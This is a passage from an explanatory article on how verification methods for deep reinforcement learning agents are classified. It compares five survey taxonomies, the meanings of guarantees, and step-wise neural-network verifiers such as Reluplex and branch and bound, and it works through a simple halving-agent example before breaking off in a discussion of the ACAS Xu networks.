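# Verification methods for deep reinforcement learning: how they are classified and what each can certify

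## What it means to verify a trained agent

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent observes a situation, picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new situation. Training aims to maximize the total reward. Researchers have trained agents to steer robots and cars, choose the quality of streamed video and set the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. An agent that earns a high reward in training may still crash in a situation that training never produced. More testing can expose such failures, but it cannot establish that none remain (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021, *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*). Verification is the attempt to establish, by proof or by statistics, that a trained agent has a stated property.

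### The agent and its environment

The usual mathematical model of the setting is the Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition probability P(s, a, s′), the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with each successive reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

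The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In general it assigns a probability to each action, and during training this randomness helps the agent explore. The randomness is usually removed in deployment. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that agents in their field mostly take the most probable action every time. Like Eliyahu and colleagues, they verify the policy in that final form, with fixed weights and one action for each observation.

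In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each such unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function of its input.

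The policy and environment form a closed loop. Each action changes the state, and the new state becomes the policy's next input. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

### A running example

Take an agent whose state x is a single number, its signed distance from a target at 0. It starts somewhere between −1 and 1, and any state with |x| of 2 or more is unsafe. Its policy is a network with two ReLU units:

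a = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. When x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. In both cases the action a is −0.5x. The next state is x + a, so each step halves x, and an agent that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Because we can work out this agent's behavior without a verifier, it is easy to see what a given method can and cannot certify about it.

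### The parts of a verification claim

A complete claim that an agent has been verified names a policy, a model of the environment, the states from which the agent may start, a specification (the required property, stated precisely enough for a machine to check) and the kind of guarantee. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write everything except the guarantee as a formal tuple. They count the specification as violated exactly when the policy, model and starting states together allow some trajectory that breaks it. For the halving agent, a complete claim would be that this policy, in the model where the next state is x + a, keeps |x| below 2 at every step for unlimited time from any start between −1 and 1, and that a proof covering every trajectory guarantees this. The claim is true because |x| never grows.

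The specification should also state the time span it covers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) defines "certified safe" separately for a fixed number of steps and for unlimited time. Its definitions also cover the states the system passes through between decisions, which is sensible, since a car can hit something between controller updates.

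Verification methods give different kinds of guarantee. A worst-case proof covers every trajectory that the model permits. If the model contains probabilities, one can instead calculate a bound on the chance of failure. Without a usable model, one can run the agent many times and infer a bound on its failure rate. That bound has a confidence level, which is how often the sampling procedure yields a correct bound. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), a robotics paper, says that simulation-based methods are more flexible and cope better with complicated dynamics, but that their conclusions depend heavily on how well the sampled conditions represent those in which the robot will work.

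Many published claims leave out the environment. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. It checks single decisions of the policy over a set of inputs, whereas multi-step verification checks whole trajectories of the closed loop. A step-wise claim about the halving agent might be that whenever x lies between 0.5 and 2, the action is negative and so points towards the target. This claim is true and takes fairly little computation to check, but it is much weaker than a claim of safety. A policy with a = −2.5x passes the same check, yet its next state is −1.5x, so it overshoots by more each time. If it starts at 1, it moves to −1.5 and then to 2.25, which is unsafe.

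### Kinds of property

Most specifications in this literature belong to one of a few types.

| Property | What it requires | For the halving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nothing bad ever happens | x stays strictly between −2 and 2 |
| Liveness | Something good eventually happens | x eventually comes within 0.1 of the target |
| Stability | Every trajectory that starts near enough to the target converges to it | x tends to 0 |
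| Robustness | A small change in the observation changes the action little or not at all | An error of up to 0.1 in observing x changes the action by at most 0.05 |
| Reach-avoid | The agent reaches a goal and meets no unsafe state on the way | x comes within 0.1 of the target without first reaching 2 or −2 |
| Reward bound | The return never falls below a stated value | If the reward at each state is minus the distance, undiscounted, the return is at least −2 |

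Two of the test problems that Landers and Doryab collect show the difference between safety and liveness well. In the cart-pole problem, a cart balances a pole whose angle must stay within a given range, which is a safety requirement. In the mountain-car problem, an underpowered car must eventually reach the top of the right-hand hill, which is a liveness requirement. The car must also not go over the crest of the left-hand hill, and the two requirements together make a reach-avoid task. Kresse and colleagues treat a trajectory in such a task as safe once it enters the goal. This convention is worth checking for, because under it nothing is certified about what the agent does after it arrives.

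A finite run can refute a safety property, since one bad state is enough. Liveness properties are harder to refute, because a good event that has not yet occurred might still occur later. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore look for runs that return to an earlier state without passing through a good one, and so could repeat forever. For some systems they replace "eventually" with a deadline. For instance, an Internet traffic controller should not keep its sending rate low for too long when network conditions are excellent.

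To check robustness, one must first set a maximum disturbance size ε and a maximum change in action d. Under the definition Zangooei and colleagues use, the actions π(x) and π(x + s) may differ by at most d for every input x in the operating range and every disturbance s of size at most ε. When the agent chooses between separate actions, such as left and right, the usual requirement is that the action not change. Zangooei and colleagues also study monotonicity, which requires the action to move in the expected direction when one input rises. For example, a higher rate of lost data packets should not make the agent send faster.

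Temporal logic is a notation for properties that extend over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes its best-known version, linear temporal logic, which adds the operators next (○), eventually (◇), always (□) and until (U) to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The paper's example is a robot in an office building that must visit two offices infinitely often, written as □◇ for each office (at every moment, another visit is still to come). The robot must also never be in the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at some point. For the halving agent, safety is □(|x| < 2), and the reach-avoid property is (|x| < 2) U (|x| ≤ 0.1).

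Signal temporal logic adds real-valued quantities and time limits, so ◇[0,4](|x| ≤ 0.1) means that x comes within 0.1 of the target by the fourth step. The halving agent satisfies this, since four halvings take 1 to 0.0625. Signal temporal logic also defines a numerical score for the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. The literature calls this score "robustness", but it is unrelated to robustness against disturbed observations.

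### Soundness and completeness

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) lets a verifier return one of three verdicts on a property: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A method is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. All the methods the paper surveys are sound, but some give up completeness for speed.

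Methods that use over-approximation replace the exact set of possible outcomes with a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set contains nothing unsafe, neither does the exact one, so the proof is valid. If it does contain an unsafe state, the agent may never be able to reach that state. Over-approximation also helps with environments that are hard to describe. Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately make the transition relation, the list of which state may follow which, too permissive. Proofs remain valid, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may rely on a transition that cannot occur in practice. A failed attempt at certification is therefore weak evidence of danger, and Kresse and colleagues state that it does not imply an unsafe controller.

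How complete a verification method can be depends on the question. Complete methods exist for checking a single decision of a ReLU network. For closed loops, Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that computing exactly which states are reachable is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous quantities such as speed with discrete modes such as on and off. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer every such question, however long it runs.

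Falsification instead searches for a trajectory that violates the specification. A genuine violation proves that the agent doesn't meet the specification, but Manganaris and colleagues note that failing to find one doesn't guarantee that it does.

A soundness theorem about exact arithmetic does not extend to the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish a proof about the network as a mathematical function from a proof about the program that runs on a real computer, which rounds numbers and may add them in a different order. They built networks whose behaviour depends on these details, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because they designed the networks to deceive verifiers, the result does not show that rounding invalidates ordinary certificates.

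### Why a policy is harder to verify than an image classifier

Many methods for verifying neural networks were developed for image classifiers. They typically check whether a small change in pixel brightness can change the label, which concerns a single run of the network. The correct label is known, but Zangooei and colleagues point out that nobody has written down the best action for an agent in each state, which is why training was necessary. Whoever writes the agent's specification therefore has to rely on general expectations of its behaviour.

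The larger difficulty is feedback. A policy partly determines which states it will meet, so a mistake at one step changes the inputs at all later steps. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every single step and still become unsafe as errors compound. Whether errors compound depends on how the agent and its environment interact. Suppose every action is off by up to 0.1. In the halving agent, the errors never add up to more than 0.2, because each step also halves the error left from earlier steps. An agent that stays where it is, with a = 0, doesn't shrink earlier errors, so ten errors of 0.1 in the same direction can move it from 1 to 2.

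Feedback also means that a failure can appear well after the decision that caused it. Kresse and colleagues describe a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. It has not yet hit anything, but no available action can prevent the collision. A check that looks only one step ahead can pass the earlier decision to accelerate, even though that decision made the collision unavoidable.

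Exact verification can require a lot of computation, because a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns of on and off, and an exact method may in the worst case have to consider each of them. To follow the policy for t steps, Eliyahu and colleagues place t copies of the network side by side. This makes one network with tn units, so the worst case rises to 2^(tn) patterns. Aurora, a published controller of Internet traffic that they verify, has only 48 units, which gives about 3 × 10^14 patterns for one decision and about 3 × 10^144 for ten.

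These are worst cases, and real problems can be much easier. The halving agent has two units, so ten steps allow 2^20 patterns, or about a million. But x never changes sign, so unless it starts at exactly 0, only two patterns occur. Either the first unit is on at every step, or the second is. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out impossible patterns early.

Finally, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) observe in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even when the network is deterministic, the environment may respond to the same action in several ways, and the verifier must allow for all of them. When some responses are much rarer than others, this can make a worst-case proof impossible for an agent that hardly ever fails.

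In a variant of the running example, a fault occurs independently at each step with probability 0.1 and turns the action into +x, so the state doubles instead of halving. From any start other than 0, enough consecutive faults cause failure. From 0.1 it takes five, which move the state through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 to 3.2. The model allows such runs, so no verifier can prove worst-case safety over unlimited time.

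Yet from a start near the target, failure is very unlikely. Let h be the probability that the distance ever reaches double its present value. Either a fault doubles it at once, or it halves and then has to double twice, so h = 0.1 + 0.9h². The applicable solution is h = 1/9. From a start at 0.1, failure takes five more doublings than halvings, so the probability of ever failing is (1/9)^5, about 1 in 59,000. At the edge of the starting range, x = 1, a single fault is enough, and the probability is 1 in 9. A useful claim about this agent has to state a probability and the start to which it applies, rather than just call the agent "safe" or "unsafe".

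## How published taxonomies classify the methods

Some surveys of verification methods for deep reinforcement learning classify them by technique, others by the strength of the evidence or by what happens when an agent proposes an unsafe action. A method can therefore have several labels, and the same label can cover different kinds of guarantee. This matters when judging a claim of verification, because terms such as "formal", "probabilistic" and even "SAT" change meaning from one survey to the next.

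### What each survey divides on

Landers and Doryab sort the methods by technique into four classes. Reduction replaces the policy network with something easier to verify, such as a decision tree or a short program. Barrier construction produces a verified safeguard that stops the agent from taking actions that would violate the specification. Reachability analysis works out which states the closed loop can reach and checks whether any are unsafe. Model checking does this too, but starts from a description of the system as a graph of states and transitions.

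Landers and Doryab warn that a method can fit more than one of these classes. They list Revel, which trains a network together with a verified fallback policy, under both reduction and barrier construction, and a method by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez under both reachability analysis and model checking. The four classes don't include methods for random environments, which the survey covers separately, or robustness, which it lists among the properties one might verify.

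Landers and Doryab's evaluation criteria suggest a simpler division, according to whether a method changes the agent's behavior. Reduction and barrier construction do, which can lower the agent's reward, so Landers and Doryab compare its reward with that of the best unrestricted policy. They evaluate reachability analysis and model checking, which do not change the agent's behavior, by running time, the number of properties left undecided and the tightness of the bounds.

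*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) groups methods by their aim. Formal verification tries to prove that the agent meets its specification, while testing generates cases in which it might fail. Of the 18 papers reviewed, dating from 2018 to early 2023, five come under formal verification and 13 under testing. The testing methods include fuzzing, which makes random changes to earlier test cases and keeps the most promising results, and metamorphic testing, which changes the input in a way that should not affect the network's output, such as adding rain to a road scene, and checks that the output stays the same.

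Mazouni and colleagues also record the information each method requires, which is often more useful than the method's label. ProVe, a tool by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, needs the network's weights but no model of the environment. Deep statistical model checking, by Gros and colleagues, treats the network as a black box but needs an executable model of the environment.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) covers a narrower group of methods. It divides learning methods into those that only encourage safety, for instance through a penalty in the reward, those with probabilistic guarantees, and those with hard guarantees. Only methods with hard guarantees count as provably safe, and the guarantee must hold both during and after training. The literature search returned 620 papers, of which 47 qualified.

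One published taxonomy groups 47 methods by how they handle actions that a safety check does not approve. Action replacement substitutes an approved action, often one from a backup controller. Action projection substitutes the approved action closest to the one the agent proposed. Action masking lets the agent choose only from approved actions.

Suppose the halving agent is still in training, and the safety check allows only actions that keep the next state between −1 and 1, which at x = 1 are the actions between −2 and 0. If the half-trained network proposes +0.5, replacement might execute −0.5, as the finished agent would, whereas projection executes 0. Masking prevents the network from proposing +0.5. This classification does not depend on how the safety check works. Krasowski and colleagues' table of general-purpose methods lists reachability analysis under all three headings.

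Manganaris and colleagues mainly distinguish policy learning, where a formal specification guides training, from policy verification, which tries to prove that a trained policy meets its specification. They then sort the verification methods by the specifications each can handle. Methods that divide the state space into finitely many cells accept the widest range of specifications, including any that can be written in linear temporal logic. Reachability methods mostly handle reach-avoid tasks. Certificate functions, which prove a property through inequalities on a function of the state, handle only requirements to stay within a set or settle to a target. Methods that accept richer specifications tend to scale worse and need stronger assumptions about the environment. The ranking does not cover run-time monitoring or falsification.

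Marzari and colleagues classify each method by several attributes instead of assigning it to one class. They record its paradigm (formal or probabilistic), its temporal scope (step-wise or multi-step), and the strength of its guarantee. They add a practical attribute, "RL readiness", which records whether one can apply the method to a trained policy without substantially abstracting or reformulating the problem.

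This is the most informative of the five schemes, but its paradigm and guarantee axes largely overlap. In Marzari and colleagues' table, every method in the probabilistic paradigm has a guarantee described as at least partly probabilistic, and no method in the formal paradigm does. Their idea of strength is also loose. They say enumeration methods, which map all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action, give the strongest guarantees. Such a map is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but it concerns single decisions and doesn't show whether the agent ever reaches those inputs.

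### Five methods in five schemes

Five well-known methods make the differences easier to see:

- VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, trains a decision tree to imitate the policy network and then verifies the tree.
- whiRL 2.0, by Amir and colleagues, looks for sequences of steps that violate a property and tries to prove by induction that none exist.
- A neural Lyapunov function is a second network whose output must fall along every trajectory, which proves stability.
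- MOSAIC, by Bacci and Parker, calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.
- CROP averages the agent's action values over random noise and derives how large a disturbance of the observation can be before the action might change.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a placement that follows from a survey's definitions but that the survey does not itself make.

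| Method | Landers and Doryab | Mazouni and colleagues | Krasowski and colleagues | Manganaris and colleagues | Marzari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Reduction | Formal verification† | Excluded | Policy learning | Formal, both time scopes, low readiness† |
| whiRL 2.0 | Model checking | Formal verification† | Excluded† | Verification, no clear subclass† | Formal, multi-step, sound† |
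| Neural Lyapunov function | No class; nearest is barrier construction† | Formal verification† | Excluded† | Verification by certificate function | Formal, multi-step, sound, sometimes complete |
| MOSAIC | Model checking, but explained under randomness | Formal verification† | Excluded† | Verification by finite abstraction† | Probabilistic, multi-step† |
| CROP | Outside the four classes, under robustness | Formal verification† | Excluded† | Verification, no clear subclass† | Probabilistic, step-wise for actions, multi-step for reward† |

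Only eight of the 25 placements come from the surveys, so their coverage overlaps less than their titles suggest. Two of the columns do not separate the methods. Mazouni and colleagues give most of their detail to kinds of testing, and none of these five methods is a testing method. Krasowski and colleagues exclude approaches that only verify a policy after training, citing Bastani and colleagues' paper as an example.

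VIPER shows why the classifications in the other columns differ. It trains a network, extracts a tree from it and verifies the tree. Landers and Doryab classify it by the extraction, which they see as a way of making verification possible. Manganaris and colleagues put it under policy learning because the extraction produces a new policy. Both descriptions are accurate. The certificate applies to the tree, and it covers the original network only if someone also proves that the two always choose the same action.

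The boundary between learning and verification is unclear in other cases too. A 2019 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues trains a policy to satisfy a temporal-logic specification in an environment where it is uncertain which basic facts hold in each state. Manganaris and colleagues discuss this method under policy learning, but Marzari and colleagues present it as a representative example of probabilistic verification over many steps.

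The taxonomies disagree about whether a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, counts as a type of method. Landers and Doryab mention Lyapunov functions only as a way to check the stability of VIPER's trees. They have a class for the closely related barrier functions, but they define it by what the barrier does at run time, which is to stop bad actions. Krasowski and colleagues treat control barrier functions as a way to define the approved actions for projection. Under the scheme of Manganaris and colleagues, barrier and Lyapunov functions belong together because both prove a property of the closed loop. Barrier functions therefore need to be distinguished by whether they prove that the policy is safe as it stands or correct the policy while it runs.

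The table in Marzari and colleagues has columns for robustness, safety and enumeration but none for stability, so the neural Lyapunov entry is ticked under safety. Stability near a target does not by itself imply safety, because an agent may pass through an unsafe state on its way to the target and still converge.

MOSAIC and CROP are hard to classify for other reasons. Model checking is a technique, randomness is a feature of the environment, and robustness is a property. A scheme that uses all three as categories will always have methods that fit two of them. MOSAIC, for example, applies model checking to a random environment. CROP is hard to place under Manganaris and colleagues' scheme because they rank methods by temporal specification, and a claim that one action will not change has no temporal part.

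Even temporal scope can depend on how someone uses a tool. Marzari and colleagues list NNV 2.0, a toolbox that computes the possible outputs of a network, as step-wise. Manganaris and colleagues discuss it among closed-loop methods, because users can combine it with a reachability analysis of the environment. The statement "NNV verified the agent" therefore doesn't specify whether the analysis was step-wise or closed-loop.

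### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

The word "probabilistic" causes more confusion than any other label, because it can refer to three unrelated quantities.

One kind of probability comes from chance in the environment, such as the 1/9 probability that the faulty halving agent eventually fails from a start at 1. MOSAIC's upper bounds also describe this kind. These are proven results about a random system and are as rigorous as a worst-case proof, although both kinds of proof depend on the model being right.

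Sampling can also provide statistical confidence. If 300 independent runs of the faulty agent, all of the same fixed length, end without a failure, one can state with 95% confidence that the probability of failure in a run of that length is below 1%. This is because an agent that failed in 1% of runs would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 4.9% of the time. The 95% confidence level is not the probability that the agent is safe.

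The last is the violation rate, the share of an input region in which the policy breaks a rule. Suppose the halving agent, without faults, must keep its action no larger than 0.4 in size for every x between 0 and 1. Its action is −0.5x, so it breaks the rule whenever x is above 0.8, and its violation rate is 20%. Nothing here is random, and the 20% is a share of inputs, not of the time the agent spends breaking the rule. An agent that starts between 0 and 1 can break the rule only on its first step, because x is at most 0.5 from then on.

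The surveys do not distinguish these meanings. On their paradigm axis, Marzari and colleagues classify as probabilistic both methods for random environments and methods that estimate unsafe regions by sampling. Yet they classify as formal a method by Kofnov and colleagues that bounds the distribution of a network's outputs when its inputs are random. That is reasonable, since its bounds are proven, but by the same reasoning MOSAIC would be formal too. Mazouni and colleagues count deep statistical model checking as formal verification, although it runs simulations and reports an estimate with a statistical error. They also include ProVe, whose violation rate is a share of the input region. Krasowski and colleagues' middle level of safety covers both methods that use a probabilistic model and methods that build a model from sampled data.

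These meanings can also occur together. A method that samples inputs to estimate a violation rate needs to report both the estimated rate and the confidence level. CROP is another example. Its certificate is a worst-case claim in that it covers every disturbance up to a given size, however unlikely. But CROP adds noise to the observations and averages over it. In practice, one has to estimate that average from samples, so the worst-case claim holds only with some level of confidence.

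### What a verdict means

Mazouni and colleagues use "formal verification" broadly enough to include methods that don't produce a proof. One is a 2018 method by Ghosh and colleagues that searches for counterexamples with Bayesian optimization. It runs the agent in a simulated environment, measures how close the agent came to breaking the specification, fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses that model to choose the most promising environment to try next. It treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes.

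If this search finds no failure, it shows only that the agent passed in the environments tested. A continuous parameter, such as the position of an obstacle, has infinitely many values between any two tested values. Ruling out failures at those values requires a further assumption about how quickly the outcome can change with the parameter. Manganaris and colleagues treat such searches as falsification, separate from proof, which is the safer practice. The method is still valuable because a concrete failure is often what a developer needs.

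In a results table, the abbreviation "SAT", for "satisfied" or "satisfiable", can mean either that a property holds or that it is violated. Mazouni and colleagues use SAT when the agent always satisfies the specification, and UNSAT, with a counterexample, when it does not. In the procedure that Marzari and colleagues describe, a solver receives the policy and the negation of the property and searches for an input that satisfies both, so "satisfiable" means that it has found a violation.

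Definition 2 in Marzari and colleagues, which covers reachability-based checks of single decisions, has a more serious problem. Let X be the set of inputs to check, Y the set of unsafe outputs and R(X) an over-approximation of the outputs that the network can produce from X. The definition reports a violation if and only if R(X) ⊆ Y, meaning that every output in R(X) is unsafe. It therefore reports no violation for a policy that chooses an unsafe action for half of the inputs in X and a safe one for the rest.

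For example, the halving agent's actions range from −0.5 to 0 for x between 0 and 1. If any action below −0.4 is unsafe, the agent commits a violation at x = 1, where it chooses −0.5. But R(X) must also contain the safe action 0, which the agent chooses at x = 0. R(X) therefore cannot lie inside the unsafe set, so there is no violation under Definition 2.

To prove safety, one needs R(X) and Y to have no element in common, or R(X) ∩ Y = ∅, because R(X) contains every real output. Manganaris and colleagues give the corresponding test for whole trajectories, in which the set of reachable states must not intersect the set of unsafe states. When the condition in Definition 2 is met, it shows that every input in X leads to an unsafe output, although a single such input is enough for a violation.

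The remaining case is partial overlap, where R(X) contains both safe and unsafe outputs. Suppose that only actions below −0.6 are unsafe, so the halving agent is safe. A verifier that calculates the range of actions as −0.55 to 0 proves this. A rougher verifier might return −0.7 to 0, which overlaps the unsafe set between −0.7 and −0.6, although the agent never takes any of those actions. This overlap comes entirely from the approximation, whereas the one in the earlier example reflected a real violation. A verifier can't distinguish the two cases from the overlap alone, so it has to calculate a tighter range, for example by splitting X into smaller pieces, or find an actual input that leads to an unsafe output.

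The error may come from conflicting notation. Landers and Doryab use Y for the outputs that the specification allows, so R(X) ⊆ Y is the correct condition for proving that the property holds. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the unsafe outputs, but in their example of a robot facing an obstacle, Y is the condition that turning left or right scores higher than driving forward, which is the safe behaviour. Anyone who writes a specification for a verifier should check whether to enter the allowed outputs or the forbidden ones, because confusing them can make a failed check look like a proof.

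### Six questions for any method

Since the labels are unreliable, it is better to describe a method by its answers to six questions.

1. **What object is certified?** It may be the policy network, a simpler policy that imitates it, a smoothed version of it, or the network together with a safeguard that changes its actions. The certificate covers only that object, so it lapses if someone deploys the original network without the safeguard.

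2. **Over what time?** The answer may be one decision, a fixed number of steps or unlimited time. A proof for ten steps allows a crash on the eleventh.

3. **Under what assumptions about the environment?** A step-wise method needs no model of the environment but also proves nothing about it. Other methods need exact equations, bounds on disturbances, probabilities or a simulator. Krasowski and colleagues allow a simplified model as long as it covers everything relevant to safety that the real system can do. If it doesn't, a proof about the model may fail in reality.

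4. **With what guarantee?** A worst-case proof, a proven bound on a probability and a statistical estimate with a confidence level are different results, and so is a violation rate. A search that found no counterexample gives no guarantee.

5. **For which property?** Stability does not imply safety, and robustness of each action does not imply either. A method that can certify several properties has certified only those that someone actually specified and checked.

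6. **When is the check made?** A check after training can reject a policy before deployment, but it cannot prevent accidents during training. A check at run time can react to the state the agent is actually in, though it has to finish before the next action is due.

MOSAIC certifies a policy after training, in a closed loop with its environment, over a fixed number of steps. It assumes a known rule for how the state changes and known probabilities that a fault will alter the action. It proves an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state. A reader told only that MOSAIC is "probabilistic" could easily mistake that bound for an estimate from test runs.

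## Checking the policy network's single decisions

A step-wise check needs no model of the environment, so general tools for verifying neural networks can do it. Marzari and colleagues consider these the most mature tools for verifying policies.

### From a requirement to a verdict

The first step is to choose the input region, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The box may describe a situation, such as an obstacle straight ahead of a robot, or the possible sensor error around one observation. Because a box treats the inputs as independent, it can contain combinations that never occur. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem about small camera movements. Its box lets each pixel vary separately between the lowest and highest values that pixel takes as the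 camera moves, so the box also contains images that no camera position would produce.

For a policy that acts on images, one can instead put an image generator in front of the controller and verify the two as one network. Another competition problem takes this approach with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

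The next step is to state which actions are forbidden in the region. If the agent takes the action with the highest score, "never drive forward here" is violated by any input in the region for which the forward score is at least as high as all the others. According to Mazouni and colleagues, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli call such requirements behavioral properties. A fixed limit on one output cannot express them, because the choice of action depends on how the outputs compare. Some networks give the best action the lowest score, so it is worth checking whether the agent takes the action with the highest or the lowest score.

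Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. For the halving agent, the claim that the action is negative whenever x lies between 0.5 and 2 looks like this in version 1.0 of the language:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 2.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.0))
```

X_0 is the input and Y_0 the action. The file describes a counterexample, an input in the region whose action is not negative, so "unsat" means the property holds and "sat" means the verifier found a violation. The verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

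Version 1.0 can describe only one run of one network, which makes monotonicity awkward to express because it compares the actions for two different inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several runs and several networks in one query. The competition used version 2.0 for 50 monotonicity queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

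### Exact solving

Exact methods translate the network into constraints. These are all linear except for the ReLU units, each of which turns a weighted sum t into an output r = max(0, t). A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) searches over combinations of units that are on (r = t) and off (r = 0), and checks whether the remaining linear inequalities can all hold together. If they can't for any combination, there is no counterexample.

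Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that t is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The unit is then equivalent to four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ uz, r ≤ t − l(1 − z)

Setting z = 1 forces r = t, and setting z = 0 forces r = 0. Tight bounds l and u on t save a lot of work, because a unit needs no z if they show that t is never negative or never positive.

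Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so the worst case is likely to remain exponential. Their contribution was an algorithm, also called Reluplex, that postpones the choice between "on" and "off" for each ReLU unit. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities that keeps a trial value for each variable and repairs values that break a constraint. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as two variables that may temporarily disagree. It repairs disagreements directly, and splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times.

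In the paper's example, a network has two hidden units and its output equals its input. Reluplex searches for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1, and finds 0.5 without splitting on either unit.

### Intervals and linear relaxation

Calculating bounds on the outputs takes less computation. Interval propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. It is sound, but it ignores how quantities that depend on the same input are related.

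For x between 0 and 1, the network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) always outputs 1, because both units are on and y = (x + 1) − x. Interval propagation finds that the first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. It then combines these ranges as if the units could vary independently, which gives a range for y of 0 to 2. An attempt to prove that y is at least 0.5 therefore returns "unknown", although the property is true.

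Splitting the input at 0.5 solves this. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first unit lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the ranges are 1.5 to 2 and 0.5 to 1, and again y is at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole region, so these bounds prove the property.

In general, a piece of width w gives a lower limit of 1 − w. Proving that y is at least 0.9 takes ten pieces, and no finite number is enough to prove that y is at least 1. The number of pieces also rises quickly with the number of inputs, since cutting the range of each of five inputs into ten gives 100,000 pieces.

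Linear relaxation avoids much of this by bounding each unit's output with linear functions of the input. These bounds are exact for a unit that is always on, so in this example the two x terms cancel and y = 1. A unit that may be on or off needs an approximation. If its weighted sum t lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, its output is at most the linear function u(t − l)/(u − l) and at least αt, for any α from 0 to 1.

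For example, if we widen the region to x between −1 and 1, the true range of y is now 0 to 1, while intervals give −1 to 2. The first unit is still x + 1 throughout, but the second may be on or off. Its upper line is (x + 1)/2, so y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. The upper limit on y depends on α. With α = 0, the limit is x + 1, which can be as high as 2, and with α = 1 it is (x + 1) − x = 1, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose name refers to this α, searches for good values of it automatically.

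Other tools use shapes that record how quantities vary together. For instance, PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes (symmetrical flat-sided shapes) through the network.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers use these limits in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier calculates limits for the whole region. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats the calculation on each part, discarding each part once it proves the property there. Meanwhile it looks for a counterexample, often by following the network's gradient towards a forbidden output.

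It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on a unit by treating the cases where the unit is on and off separately. Splitting inputs works well when the network has few of them, but splitting on units is better suited to large inputs such as images. Splitting on units also makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every unit in a part is fixed, that part is a linear problem that a solver can solve exactly.

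The competition results give a rough measure of how much branching helps. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and applies linear relaxation but never branches. It settled 92 of the 186 queries in a standard set about aircraft collision avoidance, while three tools that branch settled all of them.

### Progress on aircraft and control networks

Those 186 queries concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation by solving a Markov decision process in which the agent has only imperfect measurements of the state. They stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which researchers then compressed into 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. These networks are policies for a sequential decision problem, although they were trained to reproduce a computed table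 rather than by trial and error.

Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

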